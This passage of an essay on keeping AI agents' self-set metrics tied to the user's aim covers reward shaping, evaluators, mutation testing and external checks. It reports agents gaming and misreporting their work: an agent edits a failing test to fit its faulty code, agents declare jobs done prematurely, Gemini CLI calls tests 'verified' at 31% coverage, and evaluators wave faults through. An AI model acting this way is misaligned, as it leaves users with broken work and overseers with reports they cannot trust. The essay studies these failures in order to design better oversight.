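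The formula assumes small, smooth changes, so it applies much more directly to a model's weights than to notes or workflows, which change by whole sentences and steps. But an agent that relies on notes or workflows can also lose an old ability because new learning interferes with it, even if no metric dominates its reasoning.

### Whether a saved criterion has overridden a known aim

These studies measured whether agents became less safe or less capable. None of the studies discussed here shows literal value capture, which would require a saved criterion to override an aim that the agent still recognised and could act on. The refund case comes closest, but what the agent understood about the company's interests is unknown.

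An experimenter could test the museum agent in its third session, when it decides which import method to keep. The experimenter would run the session many times and, in half of the runs, put the museum's original request beside the two scores. The agent would need enough memory for both methods and permission to edit the note, so that it had a real alternative. If it kept the method that added everyday words only when it could see the request, the earlier deletions came from missing information. If it acknowledged that visitors needed those words and still deleted the method because of its score of 11, the agent would have put the saved criterion ahead of an aim it knew about.

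Capture is more plausible when criteria persist between sessions than within a single session. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent improved another. Contaminated tasks led to a saved instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. The instruction was not a standard of success, but a bad standard could survive in the same way if nothing in later work exposed it.

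A saved criterion can also escape review. The museum's staff would see the catalogue but not the notes that shaped it, and every import would have a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues find that commercial products favour saved material that people can inspect and edit, so review is usually possible, but the twelve passing searches give staff little reason to check the notes.

An agent's access to the request is evidence against capture only if the agent uses it. If the request is still in the project folder, a third session that opens it and restores the deleted method controls its criterion, however rigid the note looks. A session that could open the folder but never does is more like the Fitbit wearer who could ask whether all that walking makes her feel better but hasn't done so for years.

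## Keeping a self-set metric under the control of the aim

Suppose the museum's agent treated its twelve sample searches the way Nguyen's cautious walker treats a step count. When the 3,000 photographs arrive, all twelve searches still pass, but the agent rereads the museum's request because the catalogue now holds a new kind of object. It sees that none of the searches is for a photograph, so it adds one for "wedding dress". It also keeps the import method that scored 11, because that method helps visitors find things.

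An agent's self-set metric stays under the control of the aim when three conditions hold. First, the agent or someone overseeing it can revise or drop the metric. Second, something other than the metric prompts the review, because an agent that reconsiders its searches only when one fails will never question a set that passes when it shouldn't. Third, the outcome of the review depends on the aim, which here is the museum's. An agent that reviewed both import methods and then picked the one with the higher score would still have deleted the better one.

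Being able to revise a metric does not ensure that the aim controls it. The agent that cut its scrolling test to suit its own faulty code could revise the test, but it did so because the test was failing, and it based the change on what the code could do.

The control may also lie partly outside the agent. If the harness makes the agent reread the request every hour, or the museum's staff inspect the searches, the people and the software together keep the metric in check, even if the agent alone would have pursued it regardless of the request. The museum may not care who does the checking, but it matters for diagnosing value capture, since Nguyen's walker checks the step count against her health herself.

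### Why an agent needs metrics along the way

Agents have limited time and context, so they can't judge every action by the full aim, and on long jobs the full aim often gives them no feedback until the end. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) uses the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who rewards only the finished delivery may never give a reward, because the dog never does the whole task by chance. So the trainer first rewards going into the closet, then going near the slippers, then picking them up.

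Checking each step can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a job has 20 steps with two options at each, and only one sequence works. An agent that finds out only at the end whether it succeeded may have to try all 2²⁰ sequences, about a million. If a check after each step shows whether that step was right, the agent has to try at most 40 options.

*Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same point about jobs that last for days. The agent needs some way to know whether it is making progress, and it has to pass that knowledge on to its next session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes agents in later sessions that saw some progress and declared the whole job done.

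### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning has one exact result about when a progress measure is safe. Designers often add small rewards for progress to a task's main reward, a practice called reward shaping, which can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point.

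Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can serve as an estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later reward. Moving to a better state earns credit, and moving back takes the credit away.

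An example with γ = 0.9 shows the difference from an ordinary bonus. An agent stands at a checkpoint one step from the goal, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 4 and ends the task. The agent could instead step away from the checkpoint and back forever, and it has given itself a bonus of 1 for each return. The first bonus comes on the second step, so it is worth 0.9, and each later one is worth 0.81 times the one before. Circling is therefore worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent never finishes.

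If a potential of 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else replaces the bonus, stepping away gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Stepping back gives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which is worth 0.81 after the discount. Each lap loses 0.19, and endless laps are worth −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1. Finishing is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent finishes.

| Rewards | Finish | Circle for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 4 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each re-entry | 4 | 4.74 |
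| Goal, plus the potential-based bonus | 3 | −1 |
| Potential-based bonus only | −1 | −1 |

The potential lowers both of the original values by 1, which is Φ at the checkpoint. The same thing happens in general. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

and everything after the first term cancels. Every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the rewards can make the best policy worse in some environment.

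A potential can represent a checklist. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. A poor potential is not free, however. As Parr notes, it can send the learner exploring in the wrong places and slow it down, although the best policy stays the same.

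The theorem assumes that the true reward is still counted. In the last row of the table, the true reward of 4 is removed, so finishing and circling are both worth −1 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. For a coding agent, the true reward corresponds to the user getting a reusable library, and often nothing in the session measures that. The theorem also assumes that the agent adds up discounted rewards, which an agent that reads its test results and decides to stop may not do.

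So the theorem can't certify a coding agent's test suite, but it suggests how to give credit. A feature that stops working should lose its tick. The agent also shouldn't keep credit for milestones when it declares the job finished. In the example, that means setting the potential to 0 wherever the task can end, so stopping at the checkpoint earns nothing overall.

### Write the criteria before the work

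No formula defines a good library, so developers have to rely on procedure. The procedure starts with the request, because tests written after the code may only record what the code does. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, one agent first turns the request into a list of features, and later sessions build them one by one. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, which summarizes that work, reports a list of more than 200 features, all of which started as failing. The agent had instructions not to remove or edit the tests.

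That instruction keeps an agent from lowering the standard to suit its code, but it also blocks the revision that controlled use requires. As a compromise, the agent could propose a change and someone else could compare it with the request. Anthropic's advice for research projects gives the agent more freedom by letting Claude edit the file that holds its instructions. An unedited copy of the original request is then essential, because the statement of the aim could otherwise drift along with the metric.

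The main choice at this stage is how much detail to specify. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner avoided technical detail because a mistake there would carry through to the code. Before each stage, the coding agent and the evaluating agent agreed on what "done" meant. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria for its level editor.

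How the criteria are written matters mostly for weaker models. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, gave six models the same design for a task-management program in five formats, from ordinary prose to exact code definitions. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, built 33 percent of the required routes (the addresses at which the program accepts requests) from the prose and all of them from the code definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average quality varied by only 0.17 points on a ten-point scale across the formats. A person supplied every format, and all of them stated the same requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents write their own criteria.

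Structured criteria can make an agent use many more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Sonnet used an average of 433,000 tokens when it worked from prose and 1.06 million when it worked from diagrams and a numbered list of rules, for nearly the same quality. Early criteria can also be wrong, because the agent writes them when it knows least about the job.

### Let someone else judge the result

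Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. To correct this, Rajasekaran added a separate evaluator that clicked through the finished program in a browser as a user would. If the work fell below a fixed threshold on any of several criteria, the stage failed and the building agent received a list of faults.

In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built the video game program alone and then with the planner and evaluator. The version it built alone looked reasonable, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. With the planner and evaluator, the game was playable, but the full system cost more than 20 times as much. The system's own designer judged this single comparison, and the planner may account for much of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence of what the evaluator contributes by itself.

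The evaluator's reports are better evidence. When the newer Opus 4.6 built a music studio, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on but captured no sound. The builder had left these gaps even though it tested its work before handing it over. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

A separate evaluator isn't strict by default. In early runs, Claude, acting as the evaluator, found faults, reasoned that they weren't serious, and approved the work. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

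The developer has to choose whether an agent or a person judges the work. VentureBeat quotes a commentator, Brownell, on a Claude Code feature that separates the agent doing the work from the one deciding whether it is done. He thinks the feature suits jobs with a definite end, such as repairing a broken test suite, and that a person matters far more where the decision needs design judgment. With Opus 4.6, a separate evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could already do reliably alone.

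### Try the tests on work known to be bad

A test suite that passes every program gives no protection, so the tests need checking too, for instance by their mutation score, the share of deliberately broken copies of the program that they catch. In *What baby gate protects you from Claude subtly misspecifying all your unit tests*, a programmer suggests showing a test suite's writer some of the broken copies that no test caught, to see whether the writer adds new tests. This is one practitioner's advice, not an experimental result, but uncaught copies can give an agent a reason to revise its metric even when every test passes.

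The choice of faults to plant matters because those that are easy to automate, such as swapping a plus for a minus, may have little to do with what the user cares about. For the Fluent UI table, the developer could take a working library, move its sorting code into the demonstration page, and check that some test fails. None of the 222 supplied tests would have detected this fault. The developer should also run the tests on a correct version, because an agent may learn to dismiss failures if the tests reject good work.

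The tests have to run once on each broken copy, so 74 copies and a two-minute suite take about two and a half hours of computing each time the suite changes. A person or another agent also has to spend time designing faults that violate the request, and can overlook the same requirement as whoever wrote the tests.

### Return to the request at fixed points

A good criterion can stop being useful as the work improves. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories, rewarding it for a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality rose until about step 100 and then declined.

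To fix this, the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight and the older ones shared the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one counted for 1/8. A frozen copy of the original model judged the stories by comparing two at a time, and each story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. How much the changing criteria contributed depends on the task. On one fiction benchmark, the full method beat the original model in 73.9 percent of comparisons, while a version that compared pairs on fixed criteria beat it in 69.6 percent. On a set of health conversations, using ordinary scores, fixed criteria raised the result by 8.3 percent and introducing criteria one by one raised it by 13.4 percent.

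Each change followed a schedule rather than the score, which was still rising when the stories began to get worse. People had written the criteria in advance, and the model never reconsidered what a good story was. The experiment therefore supports reviewing a metric on a schedule, but it does not show that an agent can conduct the review.

An agent could review its metric after every tenth saved change, or when a new kind of input arrives. Anthropic recommends a loop that, when the agent stops, returns it to its task and asks whether it is really done, since agents tend to finish part of a long job and find an excuse to leave the rest. That question can expose unfinished work, but Anthropic's example names a target of 0.1 percent accuracy, which sends the agent back to the metric. A review of the metric itself has to show the agent the original request and ask what the current checks leave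 out.

Earlier versions should be available at each review. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version of a web design to the last one, even though the evaluator's scores generally rose from round to round.

Comparing the whole of the work with a request takes much more effort than rereading the request. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Judging each pair once on each of 13 criteria takes 364 judgments for eight answers (28 pairs) and 1,560 for sixteen (120 pairs).

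### Keep some checks that the agent did not write

In fields with established software, an agent can readily find outside checks. Anthropic's guide describes an agent that spent a few days writing a program to predict the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The agent compared its results with those of CLASS, a program cosmologists already trust, and eventually matched them to within 1 percent. If the agent had misunderstood the physics, its own tests might have contained the same mistake, but its results would still have disagreed with those of CLASS.

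*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used 16 Claude agents to write a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. According to *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, the agents could check their work against GCC, a long-established compiler. Carlini warned that the check has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

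Most requests come without a reference program like CLASS or GCC to check against. The user can instead supply a few examples of acceptable results, or try out the work at intervals. A check that the agent can run at will helps it find faults, but the agent may also start building to pass the check, as apparently happened with the 222 tests. A hidden check stays independent but gives the agent no help during the work. Using both kinds is sensible, and the hidden part can be small if the agent can't tell what it covers, much as a few known answers kept models' judgments of their own work reliable in training.

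Even a good reference covers only part of the aim. Agreement with CLASS doesn't show whether cosmologists will find the new program easy to use. Claude can't hear, so neither the agent that built the music studio nor the one that evaluated it could tell whether a song sounded good, and a person had to listen.

### When the evaluator has the same blind spots

A second evaluator adds little if it misses what the first one missed. Suppose each misses 40 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, only 16 percent of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share is

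0.4² + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6

which is 28 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 40 percent when ρ is 1. In the last case, the second evaluator has contributed nothing except its cost.

Two copies of one model could well miss many of the same faults. The GPT models' approval of most of their own faulty code suggests this risk. A different kind of check should help more than a second copy. Canedo scored programs for compliance with the design's rules using both a language model judge and an automatic checker. The scores had a correlation of only 0.21, and each method caught violations that the other missed. The low correlation could also mean that one method was unreliable, so it doesn't prove that the two together caught most faults.

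An evaluator can still be useful when it shares a model with the agent it judges. The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* was a copy of the model that wrote the stories, and people still preferred the results. Motwani and colleagues' explanation is that a model may recognise the better of two stories without being able to write one as good. This helps when the model has already learned what makes a story better, but it would not help with a requirement that both copies had misread.

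### When the evaluator becomes the new target

An agent can also start working to satisfy its evaluator. Rajasekaran's criteria for web design included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality". The phrase was meant to describe good work, but it steered the builder towards designs that looked alike.

In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) present a supervisor for agents that write software tests. They had seen Google's Gemini CLI report that its tests were "generated and verified" when the tests covered only 31 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths code can take at each decision point. After each round, the supervisor tells the agent to continue, to analyse the harder code, or to stop. It raised Gemini CLI's branch coverage by 30.9 percent relative to the agent alone, and Claude Code's by 5.9 percent.

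The supervisor learns from a reward based on the share of the remaining uncovered code that each round reaches, minus the cost. Going from 90 to 95 percent coverage counts as a gain of 0.5, because it covers half of what was left. This gives the supervisor more reason to continue when coverage is already high, but it would still count a line as covered if a test ran the line without checking its result. It uses the same measure to decide when to stop, so nothing in the design would prompt it to check whether coverage was still worth pursuing.

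A third evaluator added to check the second would need checking too. The chain has to end with someone who can compare the work directly with the aim, at least now and then. In Anthropic's system, that person was the developer, who read the evaluator's logs and played the game.

The checks also become outdated as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when it was running out of context. The developers made the harness clear the context at intervals, but Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency to rush. Rajasekaran later removed parts of the system one at a time to see which still mattered. A developer who removes an evaluator this way has to compare the finished programs directly, because the evaluator's scores can't show whether the work is worse without it.
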